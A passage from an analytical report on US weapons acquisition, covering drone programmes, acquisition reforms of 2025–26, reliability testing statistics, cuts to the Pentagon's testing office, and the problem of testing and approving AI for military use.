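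His figure is for about two months before the deadline, so the final number could have been higher. The Pentagon declined to give a final number. Hicks and Sherman, who left office in January 2025, say they do not know whether industry met the deadline and that the Pentagon may have reached the goal since. Still, several current and former officials spoke of hundreds around the time of the deadline, and none of them publicly claimed thousands.

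Officials have given different reasons for the shortfall. Two people who worked on Replicator told Steckler that relying on the services' money meant using the services' existing contracts, which were less flexible than the alternatives. A committee of officers from the services managed the selection, and they may have lacked technical expertise. One office then bought the Switchblade aircraft and another bought its munition. The *Wall Street Journal*, as cited by Responsible Statecraft, reported that the systems had technical glitches and were hard to integrate. Limited factory capacity also held back deliveries. Hicks and Sherman give no cause for any shortfall. They say the initiative was on track when they left, although late budgets had already made it harder to fund.

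Price seems a less convincing explanation. Most of the drones delivered by the deadline were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, so 3,000 of them would have cost about $300 million, less than a third of the planned budget. At that price Replicator could not have matched Ukrainian numbers, since most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. If Allen is right that thousands of drones were already on contract, officials had agreed what to buy and signed for it, but too late for the factories to deliver by August.

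People who worked on Replicator disagree about whether Hicks should have kept the services in charge. Steckler's interviewees suggest that a separate budget and new contracts would have been faster. Hicks and Sherman argue that earlier Pentagon leaders had centralised urgent purchases, which changed little about how the services bought equipment afterwards. Senate appropriators might also have blocked a central fund. Replicator continued after the people who started it left. The Pentagon moved the drone effort to a new group under Special Operations Command, and in January 2026 it announced the first purchase under Replicator 2, a second phase to stop enemy drones.

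### Checks that prevent waste

The Senate appropriators had a case for refusing the Pentagon a blanket power to start programmes. In their 2023 report they argued that it would undermine Congress's constitutional control of public money, that Congress approved most mid-year requests to start something new, and that the Pentagon was not using all the flexibility it already had. Replicator showed why the committees might want to keep control of the money. Some members of Congress struggled to find out what the initiative was buying, and their power to refuse the next year's funding gave the Pentagon a reason to tell them.

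Withholding funding until a design works can also save a lot of money. Before the Navy had finished the basic and functional design of its Constellation-class frigate, it exercised contract options worth over $3.4 billion for six ships. It later stopped work on four of them, and the other two are under review. Waiting for the design would have delayed the start of construction, but might have avoided years of trouble afterwards. Waiting would also have delayed the Army's IVAS headsets, but might have kept it from buying ones that went unused.

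GAO recommends that the Pentagon copy leading companies, which review each product at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have validated a basic version. These reviews can save time and money because managers drop bad ideas early or postpone features that are not ready. But GAO chose its 14 companies for their reputation and financial success, so it cannot show how many unsuccessful companies followed the same practices. A company can also drop a product without asking a legislature, and can often sell an imperfect first version to the customers who want it.

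Even so, it matters whether a check produces new information. Soldiers testing a headset can discover that it is unusable, but a third office confirming the same requirement is unlikely to learn anything new. Replicator's joint calls still let offices confirm requirements, but without most of the waiting.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The latest reforms begin with requirements. In 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the end of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), through which the Pentagon had approved requirements for all the services. He gave each service 90 days to begin reviewing its own requirements process. In its November 2025 strategy, the Pentagon also called for replacing the formal study of alternatives that comes before a major purchase, and proposed exploring a new path that would use commercial products to build and deliver combined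 systems within 24 months.

Portfolio acquisition executives are also replacing the programme executive officers who oversaw groups of related programmes. Each controls a whole area of capability, which should prevent the kind of split that complicated the Switchblade purchase. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defence policy, gives these executives authority over their programmes' plans and budgets and lets them change or end failing programmes. They must develop equipment in repeated cycles instead of one long sequence. The act also favours commercial products and more competition.

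Steckler warns that these changes have drawbacks. JCIDS was slow, but companies and buyers could learn from it what the military needed, and without some minimum standard they may be less sure what to build or buy. Someone must still check that Army, Navy and Air Force systems can work together. A portfolio executive's office takes on contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity work that several teams used to share, while the Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025. Central control does not guarantee speed either. A single office has run the F-35 programme for three services since 2001, yet the fighter's development finished over a decade late.

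In June 2026 GAO said it was too soon to see tangible results, but in November the Pentagon announced that its new office for unmanned systems had delivered more than 25,000 systems that year to Central Command, which covers the Middle East. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), more than 24,000 were defences against drones, over 1,300 were one-way attack drones, and just over 100 were unmanned boats and submarines. The effort cost about $782 million, or roughly $31,000 per system, so the total probably includes a lot of small equipment.

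Even on the narrower count of attack drones and vessels, this is well above the hundreds that Replicator had delivered by mid-2025. It is harder to say how much of the increase the reforms caused, because the United States was at war with Iran during 2026 and some of the groundwork predated the reforms. The small firm SpektreWorks, which makes the LUCAS attack drone, won its contract in summer 2025 through a fast-purchase scheme the Pentagon set up in 2022. By 3 December 2025 the military had deployed a squadron of the drones to the Middle East, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). LUCAS also needed less development than most new weapons because its design was a copy of Iran's Shahed drone, which had already worked in combat.

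The Pentagon also plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a competition in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). Replicator's experience suggests waiting for delivery figures before judging this plan. These numbers don't show whether the reforms will also speed up a new fighter or warship, which takes much longer to design.

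*Defense Acquisition Reform, 1960–2009: An Elusive Goal*, a US Army history published in 2011, found that major studies of defence acquisition had repeatedly reached the same general conclusions and recommended similar changes, with only minor improvements as a result. An expert panel finished another 93 recommendations in 2019. The middle tier was itself a reform, but in 2024 GAO found that most rapid prototyping programmes in the tier still planned to develop their weapons in one long sequence, with work continuing beyond five years.

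The current attempt has the support of both Congress and the Pentagon, and the power to end failing programmes addresses a real weakness. But it changes requirements and management more than the flow of money. A portfolio executive who wants to stop a programme may still see its unspent funds go to another executive's programme, and may still face opposition from legislators whose constituents build it. Congress still grants most of the money one year at a time, often late.

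## Proving that equipment survives field conditions

A programme can have a requirement, a budget and a contract and still lack equipment that works outside a demonstration. Soldiers will drop the equipment, leave it in a hot truck for a week and use it after two nights without sleep while an enemy jams its radio. Over months, dust gets into the bearings, salt corrodes the connectors and vibration cracks the solder. When something breaks, the repair crew may have the wrong spare part or a manual that doesn't cover the fault.

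American programmes look for these problems first in environmental testing, in which engineers expose samples to harsh conditions in a laboratory, and later in operational testing.

### Heat, salt and 26 drops

The Pentagon's standard for environmental testing is MIL-STD-810. It dates from 1962, and the 2019 edition describes 29 laboratory methods, including heat, cold, rain, fungus, salt fog, blowing dust, vibration and the shock of gunfire. In the usual salt-fog test, engineers spray the item with a 5 percent salt solution for 24 hours, let it dry for 24 hours and repeat the cycle. In the drop test, they drop portable equipment from about 1.2 metres onto each face, edge and corner, which makes 26 drops for a box.

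Under MIL-STD-810, engineers first work out where an item will be transported, stored and used during its life, and then choose the test methods and severity to match. A radio for a tank therefore goes through different tests from a radio for a submarine. A buyer also learns little from an advertisement for a "MIL-STD-810" laptop unless it names the methods and levels, since the maker may have run only two or three mild tests.

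Most of the methods apply one or two stresses to a few new samples for hours or days, whereas a vehicle in a desert is exposed to heat, dust and vibration together for years. Passing the salt-fog test shows that the coatings and seals are reasonably good, but engineers cannot use the result to predict how many years the equipment will last at sea. The standard does not cover jamming, which testers need real jammers to check for. The Switchblade drones that the Pentagon later bought for Replicator underperformed in Ukraine because, according to Steckler, their initial testing had not prepared them for such heavy electronic warfare.

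### Typical users and realistic enemies

Operational testing is supposed to catch problems that laboratory testing misses. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* says that it should involve realistic enemy forces and typical soldiers, rather than crews picked for their skill or employed by the contractor. The testers judge whether the system is operationally effective and operationally suitable. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes effectiveness as whether a system can do its job when everything on it works, and suitability as the extent to which everything works when someone needs it. Suitability therefore covers reliability, repair, spare parts, training and safety.

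A system can meet its written requirements and fail both tests. The key requirements for the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft called for radios, self-protection and a set number of torpedoes, but not the ability to find a submarine. The Army once planned to buy infantry sensors, and the key requirement for some was to produce a picture in which a human face was recognisable at a given distance. In a test, soldiers playing a capable enemy easily spotted the large antennas that sent the pictures back. The Army cancelled the parts of the programme it did not need, as DOT&E recounted in its report for fiscal 2016.

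### The arithmetic of failure

The simplest model of reliability assumes that failures come at a constant average rate, however old the system is. Let M be the mean time between failures. In any short interval, the chance of a failure is then the length of the interval divided by M. To finish a mission of t hours, the system must get through every interval. If there are n of them, the probability is (1 − t/(nM))ⁿ, and as the intervals become very short this approaches

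R(t) = exp(−t/M).

If vehicles run for a mean of M = 100 hours before failing, the chance that one completes a 10-hour mission without failing is exp(−0.1), or about 90 percent. Only exp(−1), or about 37 percent, would last the full 100 hours. If a unit sends out 20 of these vehicles for 10 hours, the chance that none of them fails is exp(−2), or about 14 percent.

In 2016 DOT&E estimated that the new electromagnetic catapults on the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* had a 67 percent chance of getting through one day of sustained operations without a critical failure, and less than a 7 percent chance of getting through a four-day surge. The Navy planned for 160 sorties on a sustained day and 270 on each day of a surge. If M counts launches instead of hours, a 67 percent chance over 160 launches implies a failure about every 400 launches. Over the surge's 1,080 launches, the formula gives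 exp(−1,080/400), or 6.7 percent, which agrees with the published figure. The gear that stops landing aircraft had less than a 0.2 percent chance of lasting even one sustained day, which implies fewer than 26 landings between failures.

A short demonstration would probably not have revealed the catapults' failure rate. At one failure every 400 launches, they would complete 20 launches without a failure 95% of the time.

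The same formula tells testers how long to test. Suppose they run a system for T hours and nothing fails. A system whose true mean is only M would do this with probability exp(−T/M). To claim a mean of at least M with confidence C, they need that probability to be no more than 1 − C, so

T = −M·ln(1 − C).

For M = 100 hours, T is 161 hours at 80 percent confidence and 300 hours at 95 percent. Testers can divide these hours among several copies of the equipment, but they will then learn less about wear.

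A test that allows no failures will often reject good equipment. A system with a true mean of 200 hours between failures, twice the requirement, has only a 45 percent chance of running 161 hours without one. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, it would need a mean of about 720 hours. Testers can allow one failure, but must then run the test for 299 hours to keep the same confidence. Some of the testing time is therefore a statistical necessity that no change in management will remove.

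A lower reliability requirement shortens the test. The Army first wanted its Joint Light Tactical Vehicle to travel 4,500 miles on average between serious failures. DOT&E and others objected that this was far above comparable vehicles, and the users settled for 2,400. That reduced the shortest test that could show the vehicle met the requirement, with 80 percent confidence, from about 7,200 miles to 3,900.

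Missiles need a different formula because each one is fired only once and either works or fails. To show a 90 percent success rate with 80 percent confidence, a programme needs 16 successes in a row. Most programmes cannot afford that many live shots, so they rely partly on simulations.

### How often American systems pass

The best data come from American operational tests, in which equipment often fails to meet its reliability requirement. The first four rows below come from a report by the National Research Council, which gathered the figures at the Pentagon's request. The last two come from DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

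| Period | What the figure counts | Share that passed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | Operational tests of major programmes, reliability | 41% | National Research Council |
| 1996–2000 | The same | 20% | National Research Council |
| 1997–2006 | Operational tests of major Army systems, reliability | About 33% | National Research Council |
| 2006–2011 | 52 system evaluations, reliability | 50% | National Research Council |
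| Fiscal 2016–2024 | 159 system evaluations, suitability | 48% | DOT&E |
| Fiscal 2025 | 13 system evaluations, suitability | 23% | DOT&E |

The rows do not form a single trend. Suitability is broader than reliability, and testers sometimes accept a system that misses its reliability target. Of the 52 systems evaluated from 2006 to 2011, half missed the target, but testers judged only 30 percent unsuitable. The fiscal 2025 figure covers only 13 systems. If each had the earlier 48 percent chance of passing, three or fewer would still pass about 6 percent of the time.

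DOT&E's director told the National Research Council's panel that only 30 percent of 170 systems since 1985 had failed to demonstrate their required reliability, which seems to contradict the other figures in the council's report. He may have been using the looser standard, because DOT&E had reported in fiscal 2004 that about 30 percent of systems since 1983 were "less than suitable".

In 2000 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that 80 percent of systems entering operational tests achieved less than half their required reliability.

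### Finding faults and fixing them

Reliability growth is the improvement that comes from running a system until something fails, finding the cause, changing the design and running it again. In the early 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that the mean time between failures tended to rise as a power of the total test time. If M₁ is the mean after T₁ hours of testing, the mean after T hours is roughly

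M(T) = M₁ · (T/T₁)^α.

The exponent α describes how well the engineers find and fix faults. A value of 0.3 is fairly typical, and 0.5 is very good. Progress slows because the faults that occur often appear in the first hours of testing, while each of the others may take hundreds of hours to appear.

Suppose a system reaches its operational test after 1,000 hours of testing, with half the reliability it needs. To double M, the programme must multiply its total test time by 2^(1/α). This factor is about ten when α is 0.3, so the engineers need roughly 9,000 more hours. Even when α is 0.5, they need another 3,000. The Defense Science Board concluded in 2008 that no amount of testing would make up for a development programme that had neglected reliability from the start.

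Late repairs also cost more. After seven years of producing the F-22A fighter, the Air Force needed another $400 million, partly to meet the aircraft's basic reliability requirements. Changes to a finished design can also introduce new faults. A small improvement made early can save a lot of money. A former DOT&E director calculated that 2.4 more hours between failures would have saved $592 million over 20 years on one type of Seahawk helicopter.

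The model assumes that somebody fixes the problems that the tests uncover. The Navy largely failed to do this before it declared the MQ-8C Fire Scout operational.

### The M16 in Vietnam

Early trials of the M16 rifle went well. Americans had tested versions of it since the late 1950s, and soldiers in Vietnam who used about a thousand of them in 1962 liked it. In 1964 the Army changed the propellant in the cartridges. The new powder left more residue and made the rifle fire faster than its designers had intended. The Army did not thoroughly test the rifle with the new powder before sending large numbers to Vietnam, and many of them jammed in combat. In 1967 a Marine wrote home that his unit had found its dead beside rifles the men had taken apart to clear jams.

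A House subcommittee under Richard Ichord investigated that year. It found that the Army had let the manufacturer, Colt, use the old propellant in its acceptance tests while troops were firing the new one. The rifles therefore passed with ammunition that many soldiers did not have.

Other mistakes had little to do with testing. The chamber had no chrome plating to resist corrosion in the damp. Units lacked cleaning kits, and some soldiers had heard that the rifle hardly needed cleaning. The subcommittee judged the weapon basically sound and blamed the Army's management, above all the officials who had known about the ammunition problem and not acted. The Army later plated the chambers, changed a part to slow the rate of fire, and supplied cleaning kits and better instruction. The M16 then stayed in service for decades.

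Haste explains part of this. In the rapid build-up from 1965, soldiers received rifles before the kits and training were ready. But the central mistake was changing the ammunition after the trials without repeating them, and a slow programme could have done that just as easily.

### THAAD and the rush to failure

The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) system destroys ballistic missiles by colliding with them. Lockheed received the contract in 1992, shortly after Iraqi missiles killed American troops in the Gulf War, and flight tests began in 1995. The interceptor missed its target in its first six attempts, between December 1995 and March 1999. It then hit twice that summer.

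A Pentagon panel under Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, examined THAAD and similar programmes in 1998 and described a "rush to failure". In 1999, GAO traced the failures partly to a compressed schedule, which had left too little time for ground tests and for analysing each failure before the next flight. The Pentagon also wanted an early prototype that troops could use in an emergency, which drew effort away from normal development. GAO separately criticised poor quality control in component manufacturing. According to Steckler, Lockheed itself told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame.

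Poor workmanship would have hurt a slower programme too, though engineers with more time for ground tests would probably have caught more of it. The programme redesigned the missile and resumed flight tests in 2005, and the first units received THAAD in 2008, 16 years after the contract. The early haste wasted several years and six expensive flights, most of which revealed defective parts that cheaper ground tests could have exposed. Haste does not explain the full 16 years, because hitting one missile with another was new and difficult at any pace.

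### Whether testing causes the delay

Officials who want faster fielding often complain that testing delays programmes and uses money they need elsewhere. They are partly right. A RAND report that Steckler cites puts testing at 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who earlier ran Pentagon acquisition, called DOT&E valuable but "burdensome" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. He thought scaling it back might make some sense because its scope had grown over the years.

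DOT&E has replied that tests make up only a small fraction of a programme's total cost. Both statements can be true, because development is only part of a weapon's cost and the RAND figures include more than operational tests.

Testers also have less power to stop a programme than the complaint suggests. Half of the 52 systems evaluated between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability targets, and the Pentagon cancelled none of them. After a bad result, officials can fix the fault or field the system with it. If they fix it, the schedule slips when the test report arrives, so the test looks like the cause of the delay, even though the fault was already there and would have reached the troops without the test.

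The heavily armoured MRAP vehicles bought for Iraq and Afghanistan show that testing can keep up with an urgent purchase. The programme office planned to test them only against explosions of the size specified in the requirement, which were smaller than those from bombs already in use against American troops. DOT&E insisted on testing against larger explosions. The tests exposed serious weaknesses and large differences between the versions, and the programme modified vehicles in the field and on the production line. DOT&E believes this probably saved lives. However, DOT&E is describing its own work, and the Army, which it says resisted, might give a different account.

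Some tests are a waste of time, and DOT&E has recommended cancelling several. In 2014 it advised against a planned trial of an early version of the F-35 fighter, because everyone already knew it would have little military use. The programme agreed and put the effort into finishing the aircraft. The Army rejected similar advice about a new air defence system and held the trial. The system was so immature that testers could assess less than a third of the measures of effectiveness.

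Militaries could probably save more time by testing earlier than by running fewer tests. Engineers lose days to a fault they find while the design is still on a screen, but they can lose a year if the same fault first appears in an operational test. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier and test in repeated cycles. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

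### The cuts of May 2025

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, so that someone independent of the services would judge their weapons. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end all its contractor support within a week. The memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said a review had found redundant work that was not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons. It said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

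Critics suspected another motive for the cuts. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the administration's national missile defence project, had helped trigger them. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, summed up the suspicion as "No testers, no failures". The public record does not show whether the critics were right.

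Senator Warren's office (2026) says the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office removed about 74 percent of its staff and almost 80 percent of its budget. Other published figures differ because they are based on different groups of staff. The testing office had 126 authorised civilian posts, so a limit of 30 removed 76 percent of them. Only 106 of those posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), a defence official described the cut as just over half of the 94 civilian and military staff. None of these counts includes the 100 to 200 contract staff, who did much of the technical analysis.

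The office has since recovered a little. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows 45 civilian posts in January 2026. Most of the regained posts are in space and cyber. The group that oversees land warfare had 19 posts before the cuts and five afterwards.

The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the programmes it stopped overseeing had finished testing, merged or ended, so the fall overstates the loss of scrutiny. The Army's new rifle is among those that lost operational test oversight, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste. The office's staff told GAO that they now had more programmes each, some in fields they did not know, and that the end of one contract had cut off their access to test data for about two months. They also worried that the services might use the rapid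 middle-tier path to avoid testing. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026.

GAO has not identified any weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would have caught before the cuts. That is weak reassurance, because the cuts are recent, most of the affected weapons are still in development, and a smaller office will document fewer faults. The poor suitability results for fiscal 2025 aren't evidence of harm from the cuts either, since engineers designed those systems years earlier.

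The acquisition reforms of the mid-1990s offer a rough precedent for the 2025 cuts. They abolished many military standards and cut the staff who oversaw reliability and testing. Kendall told the National Research Council's panel that the reliability problem became very serious then. The fall from 41 to 20 percent in the table is weaker support for his account than it seems, because many of the systems tested between 1996 and 2000 had taken shape before the reforms. The reforms could better explain why results stayed poor into the following decade. If the 2025 cuts do similar damage, it may also take five or ten years to appear in the figures.

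Congress has pushed back through the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its legal duties. Lawmakers also asked for a report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the Pentagon had not delivered it by May 2026. The testing office then took all of its unclassified annual reports off its website, according to Warren's office and Terrill (2026), *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Those reports were the main public source on how often American weapons pass their tests.

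## Testing and approving AI for military use

A rifle that passes a fair test will work much the same way next year and in another country, as long as nobody changes the rifle or its ammunition. American military testing relies on this consistency. Testers examine a sample of the finished equipment, and the service then depends on their results for decades. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call this approach "test now, deploy forever". They argue that it is obsolete for generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. It also works less well for simpler AI that does one task. An unchanged image-recognition program can start to fail because the landscape is different or because an enemy has found a way to fool it.

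### Unfamiliar places and deliberate deception

An image-recognition model works best on images that resemble the labelled examples engineers trained it on. On other images its accuracy can drop sharply, sometimes because of differences a person would consider irrelevant. Researchers call this brittleness. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Varied training data may not be enough to prevent this. If engineers train a model on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, each adjustment can fit it more closely to Europe and make it worse in the tropics. Both examples are illustrations and don't measure how often such failures occur.

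Such errors are also hard to notice. Unlike an engine that stops when it breaks down, a model that mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher still produces its answer in the usual form.

More data from the places where a system will operate would help, but militaries have little of it. Steckler compares them with Waymo, the robotaxi company, whose latest dataset covers over 500,000 hours of driving where its cars will operate. Even so, Waymo employs remote operators to help its cars out of difficult situations. The manager of Project Linchpin, which supplies AI to Army programmes, said in 2024 that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. An official on the Navy's surface fleet AI task force said the service captured only a tiny share of the data its warships produce.

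Fixing one weakness in an AI model can create another. When researchers trained autonomous vehicles on crash data, the vehicles learned to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more often. Testers therefore have to check a repaired model both on the task engineers meant to improve and on the tasks it used to do well.

An enemy will also try to make the battlefield look different from the training data. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by disguising themselves as trees or hiding under cardboard boxes. Both armies in Ukraine use dummy weapons made of plywood or inflated plastic, fake bunkers, and cloaks that hide body heat. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. Steckler gives no figures for how often these methods work. Engineers could probably retrain a model to recognise people under boxes, but the enemy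 could then try another disguise, and testers cannot randomly sample tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

### The limits of onboard computers

A drone that has lost its radio link to jamming can continue its mission only if its AI runs on board, on a light, low-power computer. Steckler writes that the best object detection models for such computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than laboratory versions. The figure appears to come from Sapkota and Karkee's *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), a review of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. In the review's September 2026 version, the smallest model of the newest generation scores 42.3, which is 30 percent lower than the largest model's 60.4. The score, called mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a model finds the objects in an image and draws boxes around them.

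Both scores come from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and the developers timed both models on the same powerful graphics processor rather than on a drone. The 30 percent drop comes from shrinking the model from about 72 million adjustable numbers to 3 million. Smoke, vibration and cheap cameras could make the loss in the field greater. But a drone would not necessarily miss 30 percent more targets, because a tank in an open field may be much easier to detect than a typical object in the photographs. Small models are also improving. The smallest YOLO model scored 37.3 in the 2023 generation and five points higher in 2026.

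The limit mainly affects small, cheap drones. Steckler expects that unmanned aircraft built to accompany fighter jets will soon be able to carry enough computing power and sensors. A small computer can still be useful for a narrow task. He cites a March 2025 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The strikes remained imprecise, however, and the drones still needed human pilots.

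### How many trials are enough

Suppose a model must identify vehicles correctly at least 99 percent of the time. Testers can calculate how many trials it must pass in the same way as for missiles. Let R be the required success rate, C the desired confidence and n the number of independent trials. A model that only just falls short of R would get through all n trials without a failure with a probability of about Rⁿ. The testers need that probability to be no more than 1 − C, so

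n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For R = 0.99 and C = 0.95, this gives 298.1, which means 299 trials.

| Success rate to show | Trials at 80% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence | Time for the 95% test at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | 29 | 3 days |
| 99% | 161 | 299 | 30 days |
| 99.9% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 300 days |

Cutting the permitted failure rate to a tenth requires about ten times as many trials. As with hardware, a test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A model that succeeds 99.5 percent of the time fails half as often as permitted, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of passing 299 trials in a row. Testers could allow one failure, but they would then need 473 trials for the same confidence.

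In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) likewise expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated flights or test cases where a physical system might need only a few test conditions. How much testing is worthwhile depends on what the system is used for. A 5 percent error rate may be tolerable in software that makes recommendations but unacceptable in software that controls a weapon.

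The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If testers use 299 consecutive frames from a video of one lorry, they have closer to one trial than 299.

It also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. A model that always fails in fog but otherwise succeeds would pass 99.5 percent of its trials in a place where one trial in 200 is foggy, and so meet the requirement there. If the unit moved to a foggy coast, the model might be useless for days. Testers can guard against this by requiring 299 successes in each important combination of conditions, but four types of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 24 combinations, which would require 7,176 trials.

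Generative models need even more testing because their reliability varies so much between tasks. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, an April 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, though those rates are a poor guide to current models. Even with current models, testers could infer little about how well a model ranks targets from a good score at summarising reports. To show 99 percent reliability on 20 separate tasks, they would need 5,980 trials, and a person might have to judge many of the answers.

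### When a new model arrives every month

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. If a new model arrives every month and testers run ten trials a day, they can finish the 299-trial test just as the next model appears. The 2,995-trial test takes ten months, and the force will have replaced the model repeatedly by then. Testing every model to the higher standard would take 35,940 trials a year.

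Frequent testing also gives bad models more chances to pass by luck. A model that succeeds just under 99 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. If twelve such models are tested in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 46 percent. To bring this down to 5 percent, testers would have to run each model through 543 trials.

Recorded test cases can considerably reduce the cost of testing. The smallest new YOLO model takes 0.62 milliseconds per image on a powerful processor, so it could work through 2,995 images in about two seconds. People must first collect and label the images, but they can reuse them for the next model. Engineers who see the results every month may start tuning their models to those images, so testers need to keep some cases secret and add new ones. Recorded images are less useful for testing a drone that steers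 itself, because its decisions change what its camera records next. Testing such a drone requires a simulator or real flights.

Some earlier test results remain valid when a drone's AI model changes. Tests of an unchanged airframe and radio usually do not need repeating, unless the new model draws more power or flies the drone differently.

Testers can also use an old model's results to put an upper limit on a new model's failure rate. Whenever the new model gives a wrong answer, either the old model was wrong too or the two models disagreed. The new model's failure rate therefore cannot exceed the old model's failure rate plus the share of cases on which they disagree. If the old model fails in at most 0.1 percent of cases and the two disagree in 0.2 percent, the new one fails in at most 0.3 percent. Testers can count disagreements without knowing the right answers, so they can compare the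 models on hundreds of thousands of unlabelled images. The limit applies only to conditions that those images represent, and it is of little use when the new model is so different that it often disagrees with the old one.

### Permission to use a network

Even a well-tested program needs permission before a unit can use it. Some approvals are required by law and others by the Pentagon's own rules. The January 2026 strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law.

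The most common approval concerns security. Before software can run on a Pentagon network, an official must sign an authority to operate, accepting the remaining risk that attackers could exploit it. The staff responsible for the software first document who can use it, how it protects data and what weaknesses it has. The authority covers one system in one setting, so a major change can require another review, and another military service may want to conduct its own. The Pentagon can also grant a continuous authority, which lets a team with approved security practices release updates without applying each time. This suits AI that changes every month, but security reviewers do not check whether a model's answers are correct.

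Programmers who use AI can produce new versions of software faster, and these versions need approval too. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on AI-assisted software development that took effect on 8 September 2026, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

A commercial chatbot normally runs in its supplier's data centres, so officers may not enter classified information into it. For classified work, the supplier has to provide a version that runs on separate, classified networks, and often staff with security clearances to maintain it. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry object that it did not expand its testing facilities, workforce or legal staff to match.

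### Legal review and Directive 3000.09

Pentagon rules also require lawyers to review a new weapon before a service acquires it. Many other countries have a similar duty under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but the United States has not joined that protocol. The lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets. For a weapon that uses AI to recognise targets, the answer to the last question depends partly on how often the model makes mistakes in the places where soldiers will use it. Without good test data, lawyers can do little more than rely on the developer's description. If engineers later retrain the model, the lawyers may have to review the weapon again.

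The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets additional rules for autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires that their design let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that Steckler considers deliberately loose. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every strike.

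The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. It exempts some weapons, including defences that fire on incoming missiles under human supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when a military need is urgent. The directive also requires realistic testing, and further tests after software changes to confirm that the safety features still work. A developer who replaces a weapon's recognition model every month would therefore have to repeat at least those further tests each time.

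The Trump administration kept the directive but required an update by September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argued for updating the definitions because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

The United States has used a similar definition in submissions to the United Nations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that critics find it too broad, since it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. It can also be too narrow, because it excludes software that proposes targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer nearly always agrees. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply extra oversight to any system that depends on machine learning to help choose targets or advise on lethal force, if that machine learning brings risks such as misidentifying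 targets or failing in unfamiliar places. This would apply whether or not a person makes the final decision.

The proposed test would include software that suggests targets and exclude most mines. It would also require reviewing many more systems, and the Pentagon is short of reviewers.

### GAO's audit of AI oversight

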